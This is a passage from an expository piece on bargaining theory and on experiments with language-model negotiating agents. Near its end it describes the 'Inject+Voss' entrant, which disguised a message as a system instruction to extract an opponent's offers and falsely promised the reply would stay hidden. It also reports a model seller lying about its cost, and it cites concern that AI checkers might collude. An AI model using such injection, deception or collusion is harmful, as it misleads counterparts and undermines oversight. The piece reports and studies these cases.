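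With several goods, players can also lie about which goods they prefer, and no single lie is best against every claim the other might make. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studied a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. It showed that, in equilibrium, lying can lead to the same allocation the players would have reached by splitting every good equally and then trading at market prices. That allocation is efficient, but Kıbrıs notes that manipulation can also lead to inefficient ones.

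Lies about the fallback point can prevent a deal. In the earlier division of 100, where the true fallbacks are 20 for Row and 40 for Column, Column can claim a fallback of 60 and get 70 instead of 60. But if Row also lies and claims 50, the claimed fallbacks add up to 110. An agreement then seems to offer no gain, and the players lose the true surplus of 40.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

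Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that with one buyer and one seller, it is generally impossible to design a rule that removes the temptation to lie and still completes every worthwhile deal.

In their model, a seller owns an item that is worth c to them and v to the buyer. Each knows only their own number and treats the other's as an independent random draw from a known range. Every number in each range is possible and the ranges overlap, so the traders cannot be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite consider four requirements for a trading rule:

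- Each trader does best to report their true number if the other does (incentive compatibility).
- A trader who knows their own number never expects to lose by taking part (individual rationality).
- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no outside subsidy (budget balance).
- The item changes hands whenever v is greater than c, and never when c is greater than v (efficiency).

No rule meets all four requirements. This result covers informal haggling as well as formal rules. For any equilibrium of a bargaining game, a mediator could ask both traders for their numbers, work out what each would have done in the game, and carry out the outcome. A trader who could gain by lying to this mediator could also have gained by acting differently in the original game, which is impossible in equilibrium. So if some way of haggling met the other three requirements, an honest rule would meet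 all four. Economists call the idea that an honest rule can reproduce any equilibrium the revelation principle.

The case where v and c are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 shows why the requirements clash. Under an efficient rule, a buyer with value v gets the item with probability v, the chance that the seller's cost is lower. A buyer with a value of 0.61 who reports 0.60 would make the same purchases at the same prices as a buyer whose value is 0.60, but would gain 0.01 more from each. To keep this buyer honest, the rule must therefore give them an expected gain at least 0.6 × 0.01 higher than that of the buyer at 0.60.

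We can add up such steps, starting from a buyer with value 0, who must expect a gain of at least 0. A buyer with value v must therefore expect a gain of at least v²/2, and this minimum averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, a seller with cost c must expect a gain of at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6.

The two traders must together gain an average of 1/3 if they are to report honestly and take part willingly. But the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c half the time, and then by an average of 1/3, so efficient trade creates an expected surplus of only 1/6. An outsider would have to add another 1/6 on average, as much as the expected surplus from trade.

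### How much the traders lose

Myerson and Satterthwaite also found the best that voluntary trade can achieve without a subsidy. In the uniform case, the item changes hands only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. A gap of d between value and cost has probability density 1 − d, so the expected surplus is

∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64,

or about 84 per cent of the full 1/6. The traders forgo 7 out of every 16 worthwhile deals, but these are the deals with the least to gain.

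A simple game can reach this result. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, which Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had found, the buyer names 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller names 2c/3 + 1/4. If v is 0.6 and c is 0.4, they name 0.483 and 0.517 and miss a deal that would have given each of them 0.1 at a price of 0.5. Each accepts losing some small deals in return for better prices on larger ones, so neither has reasoned badly. The same game has another equilibrium in which the buyer always names 0, the seller always names 1, and they never trade.

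| Arrangement | When they trade | Expected surplus | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full efficiency, with a subsidy** | v > c | 1/6 | 100% |
| **Best voluntary rule** | v − c ≥ 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| **Fixed price of 1/2** | v ≥ 1/2 ≥ c | 1/8 | 75% |
| **Broker who maximises profit** | v − c ≥ 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

The fixed price does fairly well for such a simple mechanism, in which each trader only has to say yes or no. Tossing a coin to decide who makes a single final offer also yields 1/8 here. *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies this arrangement. The last row shows how letting a mediator profit from its position reduces the surplus for the traders. A broker who controls the only channel for trade buys at a lower price than it sells at, which rules out more deals, and it keeps half of the surplus that remains.

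Other distributions can make the loss larger. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that the loss is at most half of the full surplus when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best voluntary rule always captures at least half of the full surplus, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier work had shown only that the highest possible guarantee was between 0.317 and 0.736 of the full surplus.

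Evidence from real disputes partly fits the theory. In studies of union contracts that Wolitzky summarises, strikes seem to be longer and more frequent when there is more uncertainty about private information. In laboratory experiments, private information clearly changes how people bargain, but there is little evidence that they play the equilibria the models predict.

The theorem also implies that missing some gains from trade is not by itself a sign of poor bargaining. In the uniform case, two agents that average 84 per cent of the possible gains are doing as well as self-interested traders can. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that even its strongest agents left some gains unrealised, and mentions the theorem as context.

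### Ways around the theorem

A subsidy restores efficiency, but in the uniform case an outsider would have to pay 1/6 to raise the surplus by only 0.026. The traders could provide the money themselves if they signed a contract before learning their numbers. If each paid 1/12 into a fund to cover the shortfall, each would expect a net gain of 1/12, or 0.083, compared with 0.070 under the best voluntary rule. The contract has to be binding, because a buyer who later learns that their value is below about 0.41 expects a loss and would rather withdraw.

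If an inspector can verify v and c, the traders don't need to be rewarded for reporting them honestly. They can trade at the price halfway between v and c whenever v is higher. The inspector might examine a firm's accounts or the instructions an owner has given to a software agent, though an owner who expects an inspection may write misleading instructions.

More traders also help, because each has less influence on the price. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, cite results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. They also question the theorem's assumption that a trader's willingness to pay does not depend on their wealth. If people want the item more as they get richer, efficient trade between two people is possible when their utilities do not respond too strongly to their private information.

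Private information does not always prevent efficient trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. Trade is worthwhile only when the cost is 1 and the value is 3, and a fixed price of 2 lets that trade happen. But if the cost can also be any number between 1 and 4, and the value any number between 0 and 3, however unlikely those numbers are, no voluntary trading rule is fully efficient without a subsidy.

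The theorem also applies only when both sides have private information. If everyone knows the seller's cost, the buyer can offer that amount whenever the item is worth more to them. If the seller makes the offers, the result depends on whether they can refuse to lower their price. Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the buyer's value is uniform from 0 to 1. A seller who can make only one offer asks 1/2, and the traders get 75 per cent of the possible surplus.

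A seller who can keep making offers will be tempted to cut the price after each refusal, and buyers who expect this will wait. In an equilibrium Wolitzky describes, the seller's first price is only 0.09 when the discount factor is 0.99 per round. I calculate from his formula that the traders get about 95 per cent of the surplus and lose the rest to delay.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied negotiations of this one-sided kind between language-model agents, where only the buyer had private information about demand. Nine models reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of 9,840 negotiations. The theorem does not rule out such a high rate. Nor does the rate show that the contracts were efficient, because the agents were also negotiating over quantity and could have agreed on an inefficient one.

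### Giving AI agents more information

If private information is the obstacle, as the theorem implies, agents might do better when they know more about each other. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In the main experiments, each model played against copies of itself and was told to maximise its own gain. The researchers kept the markets and rules the same and varied only what they told the agents.

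With the least information, an agent knew only its own values or costs. The coarse level added a hint about the other agents, such as a ranking, and full information added their exact values or costs. The table shows some results for trade and auctions, as percentages of the largest possible total gain.

| Setting and model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade: GPT-6 Sol** | 97.7 | 90.8 |
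| **Trade: GPT-5.1** | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| **Trade: GPT-6 Luna** | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| **Trade: Claude Sonnet 5** | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| **Auction: Claude Opus 5.5** | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| **Auction: Grok 4.7** | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| **Auction: GPT-5.1** | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| **Auction: Claude Sonnet 5** | 93.6 | 92.0 |

In the trading game, two agents exchanged up to eight messages about swapping two resources. The coarse hint was which resource the other agent valued more. Exact values can reduce the total gain by showing an agent that the other would accept a lopsided trade. Suppose A owns two units of X and one of Y, while B owns one of X and two of Y. A values each X at 30 and each Y at 70, and B values each X at 70 and each Y at 30. Swapping two X for two Y gives each agent a gain of 80. If A gets two Y for only one X, A gains 110 and B gains 10, so the total falls from 160 to 120. If A knows only which resource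 B values more, it can be sure that B gains from an equal swap, but not that B would accept the lopsided one. B's exact values would show A that B still gains from it.

Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it increases the proposer's gain but reduces the total gain. In markets that gave the second agent more scope to make such counteroffers, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5.

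Models that had done badly with rankings alone improved, because exact values helped them find better trades. GPT-6 Luna, for example, did better overall even though it made more extractive counteroffers. When the researchers increased the number of resources to ten, which made good trades harder to find, full information improved the results of nine models and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged.

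In the bargaining game, a seller and a buyer negotiated the price of a single item. A mutually profitable price always existed, and the coarse hint was a statement of that fact. Every deal produced the same total surplus, so Erdogan and colleagues scored the product of the two gains, scaled so that an equal split counted as 1 and no deal as 0. When the agents could exchange six messages, full information raised the average score for seven models and lowered it for three.

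The largest drop was for Grok 4.7, from 0.71 to 0.17, which reflects a much less equal division of the surplus rather than inefficiency. Its agents reached agreement every time, compared with 80 per cent of the time with coarse information, and realised more of the total surplus. With full information, Grok 4.7 sellers who spoke first got 98.7 per cent of the surplus. Standard theory predicts something close to this, because there is no penalty for delay in this game and the agent that speaks first also makes the last offer, which the other can only accept or refuse.

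In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each named one price without discussion. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. The coarse hint ranked the buyers by value and the sellers by cost. Full information reduced the total gain for every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

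The agents' prices still paired the right buyers and sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, all ten models would have achieved over 99 per cent of the maximum. But with full information, sellers set higher markups over their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their values in nine, so many bids fell short of the asking prices.

Erdogan and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing between information that helps agents find a valuable deal and information that helps an agent claim more of that deal's value. Once agents know enough to find good deals, further detail may mainly encourage them to demand more.

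The size of these effects is uncertain. The researchers ran the models with low reasoning effort, and their confidence intervals account for variation between markets but not between a model's repeated answers to the same prompt. They also chose markets with particular features, so the averages do not describe markets in general. Some of the effects persisted when different models played each other. All six pairings tested did worse in auctions with full information, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

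### Why this is a different failure

In the theorem, deals fail because traders who don't know each other's values have good reason to hold out for a better price. Full information removes this obstacle, so the auctions have equilibria in which every worthwhile trade happens. In one such equilibrium, all the traders who should trade name the same market-clearing price.

But many such prices may exist, and buyers and sellers rank them differently, as in Nash's demand game. If a buyer who values the good at 80 offers 40 and a seller whose cost is 30 asks for 70, they don't trade and both get nothing. The agents could avoid this loss by agreeing beforehand on a rule for setting the price, but the theorem implies that they would still miss some worthwhile deals under any rule.

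The two failures also tend to affect different deals. Private information mainly prevents deals with little to gain, while full information gives agents more to dispute when the gains are large. In bargaining between different models, full information raised the scores of all six pairings when the surplus was small, by 7.7 to 77.7 points on a 100-point scale. When the surplus was large, it lowered the scores of all three pairings that included GPT-5.1, by 13.3 to 28.4 points. In auctions between copies of the same model, full information increased trades for several models when margins were narrow, but reduced them for nine models when margins were wide.

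One negotiation with the least information shows how a misreport can hinder a small deal. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4, and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a value of 26.6. When the buyer offered 25, the seller falsely replied that this was below its cost. The buyer's private notes show that it took the claim as evidence of a higher cost, and it raised its offer to 26. The seller refused this final offer too, although accepting it would have brought a gain of 3.6.

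A perfectly rational seller might have told the same lie but would have accepted the last offer. But the best voluntary rule would also have missed this deal. Values and costs in this experiment ranged from 20 to 100, so the rule would require a gap of 20, a quarter of the range, and the actual gap was only 4.2.

Erdogan and colleagues also tested a mediator, another copy of the same model told to maximise the total gain. It proposed one trade, and both agents had to accept it. With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum, while agents who negotiated directly did better when they had only rankings. This suggests giving exact values to a mediator but not to the negotiators. However, the researchers gave the mediator the true values. A mediator that had to ask self-interested agents for their values would face the problem in the theorem, because the agents could gain by lying.

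## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments

A mediator that acts for the players can sustain cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma because its action for one player depends on whether the other has also delegated. Computer programs can sustain cooperation in a similar way without a mediator if each can read the other's code before acting.

Suppose Row and Column each submit a program to play for them. Each program receives the other's text as input and then cooperates or defects. In 1984 the economist Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. The table compares this matching program with two programs that ignore their input.

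| | Column: always cooperate | Column: always defect | Column: matching program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Row: always defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row: matching program** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both players submit the matching program, both get 3. If one player switches to any other program, the two texts differ, so the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Moshe Tennenholtz called this kind of equilibrium a program equilibrium in 2004. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect.

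### Programs that tolerate differences

Under exact matching, two programs that behave identically but differ by one space will defect against each other, so their owners have to agree on every character of the text.

One more tolerant program is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. It checks every proof up to a certain length and cooperates only if one shows that the other program will cooperate with it. If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot can't be exploited, however the other program is written.

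Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search long enough proofs, as Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022. This result is not obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. It follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both copies cooperate. The system can prove from the copies' code that a short enough proof of S would make both cooperate. So it can prove S, and both copies find the proof.

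Programs can also simulate each other, but if each starts by simulating the other, neither finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and the copying makes both programs cooperate. If the probability is 5 per cent, a program that always defects against Oesterheld's program gets only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average.

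Each of these programs needs full access to the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues also model programs with only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread through a population. They consider this a risk as well as a benefit, because AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work might collude.

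### The choice of agreement returns

The same method can support many other agreements. The players can pick a target, such as the coin toss between mutual cooperation and Row alone defecting, which is worth (4, 1.5). Each then submits a program that plays its part against a matching program and punishes any other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) summarise the resulting folk theorems in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Any feasible combination of payoffs can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least what they can guarantee alone. The same is true of repeated games, but here one round is enough.

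It also leaves the players with the same problem of choosing an agreement. In the asymmetric concert game, Bach gives (4, 1), Stravinsky gives (2, 2) and going to different concerts gives (0, 0). If Row submits a matching program for Bach and Column submits one for Stravinsky, the programs don't match, so each punishes the other.

### Improvements that are safe to accept

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) model players who delegate a game to representatives whose skill they trust. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves every player at least as well off, however the representatives would have played under the original instructions. Players can therefore accept the change without first settling how the game would be played.

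In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two parties who replace a war over territory with a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning. To put numbers on this, suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and each sends a delegate who can demand 80 or yield. If both demand 80, the countries go to war. Each is equally likely to win, and each loses 50 in the fighting, so the war's expected value is 0 for both.

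| | B demands | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands** | 0, 0 | 80, 20 |
| **A yields** | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |

If the countries agree to draw lots instead of fighting, each expects 50 when both delegates demand. But delegates who know this have no reason to yield. By demanding rather than yielding, a delegate now gets 80 instead of 50 if the other yields, and an expected 50 instead of 20 if the other demands. Both would demand, and a country that would otherwise have got 80 would expect only 50, so the lottery alone is not a safe improvement.

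To make it safe, the countries also instruct their delegates to treat the lottery as worth 0, the same as war. The delegates then face the same game as before and have no reason to play it differently. If they would have agreed, nothing changes. If they would have gone to war, each country expects 50 instead of 0. In the mixed equilibrium, for example, each delegate demands with probability 0.6, so war would break out 36 per cent of the time, and the change raises each country's expected payoff from 32 to 50. The countries don't have to know how likely war was, or agree about it.

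### Keeping the incentives to yield

Sauerberg and Oesterheld achieve something similar without giving anyone artificial preferences. In one of their examples, two drivers, Row and Column, play a version of Chicken in which each gets −9 if they crash. If one dares and the other yields, the one who dares gets 5 and the one who yields gets 1. If both yield, they get 3 each. Column has a third action, conceding, which gives Row 8 and Column 0. Column would never choose it, because yielding is always better for Column.

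Before they act, the drivers each write "dare" or "yield" on a piece of paper. They have already committed to actions and payments that depend on what they both write. If Row writes "dare" and Column writes "yield", Column concedes and Row pays Column 3, so they get (5, 3) instead of (5, 1). The commitments make every payoff half its original value plus 2.5, and no payoff is lower than before. This rescaling doesn't change how either driver ranks gambles, so each should write the action they would have taken without the commitments.

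Some of the damage has to remain, because otherwise the drivers would be more willing to dare. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both yield, so each driver's expected payoff is −2 instead of −9.

If Column cannot concede, every outcome except a crash has a total payoff of 6, and payments between the drivers can't produce a safe improvement. But they can avoid the crash by involving an outsider. Each driver writes down a choice, but both commit to yield in practice and to make whatever payments give each the payoff that the written choices would have produced. If both write "dare", they each pay the outsider 12, which leaves them as badly off as a crash would.

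The outsider pays for this promise in advance. In the mixed equilibrium each driver writes "dare" with probability 1/6, so the promise is worth 24/36, or 2/3. If the outsider pays that much, the drivers' expected total rises from 5.33 to 6. The outsider is making a bet and could lose money, so the improvement is safe only for the drivers.

In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that safe improvements of this kind existed much more often when payments were allowed. But a game can have several safe improvements, and the players may rank them differently. Payments tended to make this disagreement harder to resolve, because they also let one player claim more of the gain.

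### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) ask whether players would adopt such improvements individually, without first agreeing on one. In their model, each player chooses the program with the highest expected payoff, given possibly mistaken beliefs about which program the other will submit.

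In the asymmetric concert game, Row might believe that Column has probably submitted a program that goes to Bach if Row's program always goes to Bach, and goes to Stravinsky otherwise. Row then does best to submit "always Bach". If Column has the corresponding belief about Row, Column submits "always Stravinsky", and both get 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' remedy is to add a renegotiation step to whatever program a player would have submitted. If both programs have this step, each computes what the original programs would do and proposes an outcome at least as good for both players. If the proposals match, the programs play that outcome. Otherwise, they do what the original programs would have done. Adding the step cannot hurt a player unless the other program punishes them for it, and DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players don't expect such punishment.

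The programs may still make different proposals, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list all the outcomes it would accept. If the lists overlap, a rule known to both programs selects an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for both players. The players don't need to bargain over this rule, because they can get the same results under a different rule by changing their lists.

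### A guaranteed minimum

At every efficient outcome of the concert game, including lotteries between the two concerts, Row gets at least 2 and Column at least 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the pair (2, 1) the Pareto meet minimum. These payoffs are feasible but inefficient. The friends can get them, for example, from a lottery in which they both go to Bach, both go to Stravinsky or miss each other, each with probability 1/3.

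Suppose the programs would otherwise end up at (0, 0), where Row's payoff is listed first. Row can add to its list every outcome that gives Column exactly 1 and Row at least 2. These outcomes form a line segment from (2, 1) to (4, 1). Column can add every outcome that gives Row exactly 2 and Column at least 1, and these form a segment from (2, 1) to (2, 2). The segments meet at (2, 1), so Row can get at least 2 and Column at least 1.

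If Column's program rejects everything Row adds, Row is no worse off. If it accepts one of the additions, Row gets at least 2 instead of 0. The additions give Column no more than it would get by going to Bach. If Row also listed a coin toss between the concerts, worth 1.5 to Column, Column would have a reason to replace a program that accepts Bach with one that holds out for the coin toss.

Each list also has to depend on the other. Suppose both programs would accept (3.6, 0.9), a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of Bach and a 10 per cent chance of missing each other. If Row always listed (2, 1) too, and Column's list included it, the selection rule might choose it, giving Row 1.6 less. Row's program therefore first computes the outcome without any additions, then adds only outcomes that are at least as good as that one for both players.

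The main theorem is that a player weakly prefers to make these additions to whatever program they were going to submit. If both players use such programs, each gets at least their lowest payoff on the Pareto frontier. The preference is only weak because a player may do equally well without the additions. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players add outcomes to their lists when doing so leaves them no worse off.

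In the repeated concert game, (2, 1) was also the most Stastny and colleagues' agents could get when each followed the fairness rule that favoured its own side. The additions guarantee that amount without requiring the players to agree on what is fair.

The guarantee protects players only from outcomes that are worse for them than giving in completely, so its value depends on the game. In the Chicken example, each driver gets at least 1, the payoff from yielding to a driver who dares, which is much better than −9. But suppose two players can divide 100 in any way and get nothing if they disagree. Giving all 100 to either player is efficient, so each player's guaranteed minimum is 0, the same as if they fail to agree.

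### Why the guarantee cannot be higher

A player who expects the other to give way may not want to offer more than the minimum. Suppose Row is deciding whether to list the coin toss, which is worth (3, 1.5). Row thinks that without it, Column's program will accept Bach with probability p and otherwise hold out until they settle at (2, 1). Row's expected payoff is then 4p + 2(1 − p), which is more than 3 if p is above 1/2. In that case Row does better not to list the coin toss, even if Column would certainly accept it.

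Column does the same calculation with payoffs of 2, 1 and 1.5. It also prefers not to list the coin toss if it thinks Row's program will probably give way. If both players are this optimistic, they end up at (2, 1), although the coin toss would give each 50 per cent more.

More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, even if each round has to improve on the last, some beliefs lead both players to make concessions so small that they can finish arbitrarily close to the minimum, however many rounds they have.

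### Harder demands

Protection against conflict can make a player more demanding. Suppose Column's program would have accepted Bach because holding out risked a payoff of 0. Once Row's program offers (2, 1) as a fallback, Column gets 1 from accepting Bach and at least 1 from holding out. Holding out is then better for Column if there is any chance that Row's program will give way. If Row's program doesn't give way, Row gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got from Bach.

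The theorem excludes this possibility by assuming that each player is certain the other won't respond to the additions by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that Column has no incentive to bargain harder, because the additions give it nothing better than it could already get. But Column may still gain by holding out if it is unsure which program Row will submit.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé did this work, acknowledges the problem in its research agenda. It says that the algorithm in the 2025 paper offers the fallback unconditionally, "which invites exploitation", and should be reworked. One repair would be for Row's program to offer the fallback only if Column's program bargains no harder because of the offer. Column would then lose the fallback if it held out because of the offer. But Row's program would have to verify how Column's would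 have behaved against a program that made no such offer.

Owners might also make higher demands from the start because they expect protection from conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two tests. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side refused to take part in the safe improvement. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known about that refusal before choosing them. An agent that demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side takes part passes the first test. It fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known the other side would refuse. The agenda leaves open which test the other side should insist on.

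### What the players must know and when they commit

The theorem requires readable code, because each program has to detect that the other renegotiates and compute how the other would respond. The players needn't trust each other's promises during renegotiation, because the programs carry out the result automatically. But the code each player reads must be the code that runs. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe this as an idealisation, and suggest that bills on climate policy or smart contracts (programs that carry out agreements on a blockchain) could provide more limited forms of conditional commitment.

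The players must also know each other's payoffs. Row can't limit Column to what Column would get from Bach without knowing how much Column values each outcome. Macé and colleagues think they could extend the result to private information by using programs that reveal it under certain conditions, but they leave this for future work in the 2025 paper.

The theorem also assumes that the players commit simultaneously, so that neither can influence the other by moving first. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work in which the core argument did not seem to need this assumption, but says it has to check this more carefully. Delays in verification can also make commitments dangerous. For example, two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource before either learns that the other has done the same.

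The Center on Long-Term Risk is also studying surrogate goals. An owner designs an agent to care about some new, harmless goal slightly more than about what the owner values. Anyone who wants to threaten the agent then does better to threaten the new goal, and if they carry out the threat, the owner loses little. The other side might have less to verify, perhaps only the change of goal and not how the agent would have behaved in other situations. As in the territory example, the agent still has to make the same concessions as before, or the other side may object to the change.

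### Could AI agents make such commitments?

Language models can already write programs for games of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs that could read their opponents' code, and found cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising strategies. The commitments are binding in such a game because a submitted program determines its player's action. Outside an experiment, someone who reads an agent's program or instructions also needs assurance that the agent will follow them and that its owner won't replace them.

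A language model is also much harder to analyse than a short program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's policies. This requires no formal proof, but a mistaken interpretation could lead an agent to cooperate with one that defects.

Some safe improvements don't require agents to read each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that the players can verify after the game. In the written version of Chicken, each driver can check whether the other acted and paid as they wrote they would. This would be easier to arrange between existing AI agents than reading each other's code, although someone still has to enforce the commitments.

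The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments that would rule out safe improvements, or fail to suggest a safe improvement when one would clearly help. Its researchers report, from what they call anecdotal evidence, that the models they have tried mostly reason poorly about these ideas, even when given substantial background material.

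## How language-model agents bargain in experiments

Language models have rarely made commitments that depend on another agent's code, but researchers have recorded them in well over 100,000 ordinary negotiations. The agents usually reach a deal, but it is harder to tell whether the deal is good, because it may waste much of the possible gain or give nearly all of it to one side.

Liang and Xu's agents agreed on a supply contract 98.9 per cent of the time. Liang and Xu also measured how many rounds the talks took and what share of the largest possible surplus the contract captured, before and after a discount for delay. If payoffs lose a tenth of their value each round, a contract that captures 90 per cent of the surplus in the fourth round is worth 66 per cent of it after the discount (0.9 × 0.9³). Their benchmark is an equilibrium for rational bargainers with the same private information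 as the agents, in which the two sides agree within two rounds whenever there is something to gain.

None of these measures covers how the surplus is divided. If a seller with a cost of 20 sells for 22 to a buyer who values the good at 100, the deal is fully efficient, but the seller gets only 2 of the 80 units of surplus. The measures also don't show what would happen if the other side tried to exploit the agent.

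### Deals that fall short of the frontier

When price is the only issue, every deal that benefits both sides is efficient. With several issues, two agents can agree on a contract even though a different one would make them both better off. Suppose fast delivery is worth 30 to the buyer and costs the seller 10. A contract without it gives up a joint gain of 20, whatever the price. If the buyer paid 20 more for fast delivery, both would be 10 better off.

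*From Chats to Markets* (2026) measured losses of this kind in 160 buying and selling tasks. It expresses each side's gain as a share of the largest possible total gain, so the two shares add up to 1 on the Pareto frontier. It counts a deal as efficient if it lies within 0.05 of the frontier. A Claude model did best, reaching the frontier 21.2 per cent of the time, compared with 14.5 per cent for GPT-5.4.

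The study also tested fairness, counting a deal as fair if the product of the two shares was at least 0.20. Nash's solution here is an equal split, which gives 0.25. The test is lenient, since a split of 28 to 72 on the frontier passes. Each of the two models still reached a deal that was both efficient and fair only about 8 per cent of the time. Well over half of Claude's efficient deals were too lopsided to pass, compared with fewer than half of GPT-5.4's.

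At best, only a fifth of deals were near the frontier, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence of efficiency. Private information could explain part of the shortfall, because even a skilled negotiator may have reason to hide which terms it values most.

### Warmth and the cost of deadlock

The largest body of data comes from a competition inspired by Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent then negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the differences between them came from the instructions alone.

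The final had three scenarios. In one, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of a chair. In the other two, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate. These two covered several issues, so the agents could increase their combined payoff by trading concessions. For example, a tenant who cares most about the rent might accept a longer lease in exchange for lower rent from a landlord who cares most about avoiding vacancies.

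The researchers used another model, GPT-4.5, to score how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Warmer agents reached deals more often. In scenarios with several issues, they also earned more points for themselves and created more value in total. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned less than colder ones, and warmth no longer had a significant effect on total value. Dominant agents claimed more when they reached a deal.

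An example with invented numbers shows how both results can hold. A tough agent that gets 60 points from each deal but closes only half its negotiations averages 30 points per negotiation. A warm agent that settles for 45 points but closes 80 per cent averages 36. The warm agent gets worse terms but a higher average because it less often ends with nothing.

The comparison among completed deals excludes failed negotiations, which differ from agent to agent. A tough agent's completed deals are mostly with partners who gave way, which may explain some of its advantage. Participants also chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in other respects, but the analysis accounts only for warmth and dominance. The organisers reminded every agent that it could walk away, which probably made deadlock more common.

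The version published in the journal PNAS in 2026 covers over 180,000 negotiations, according to a press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026). One entrant, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get as much as it could from the deal. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its aims, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before every negotiation.

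Another strong entrant, "Inject+Voss", used a trick that would not work on a person. It disguised a message as a system instruction, asking the other agent to list its offers from opening to best and final, and falsely promising that the sender would not see the reply. It then used the reply to claim more of the value.

A trick like this can make trade more efficient. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem implies that two agents who hide their limits may miss a deal with a small surplus. But a buyer who has seen the seller's lowest price can always offer slightly more, so the deal goes through and the buyer gets almost the whole surplus. It is uncertain how well the trick would work today, since later models may be harder to fool than GPT-4o-mini.

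### Tournaments depend on who enters

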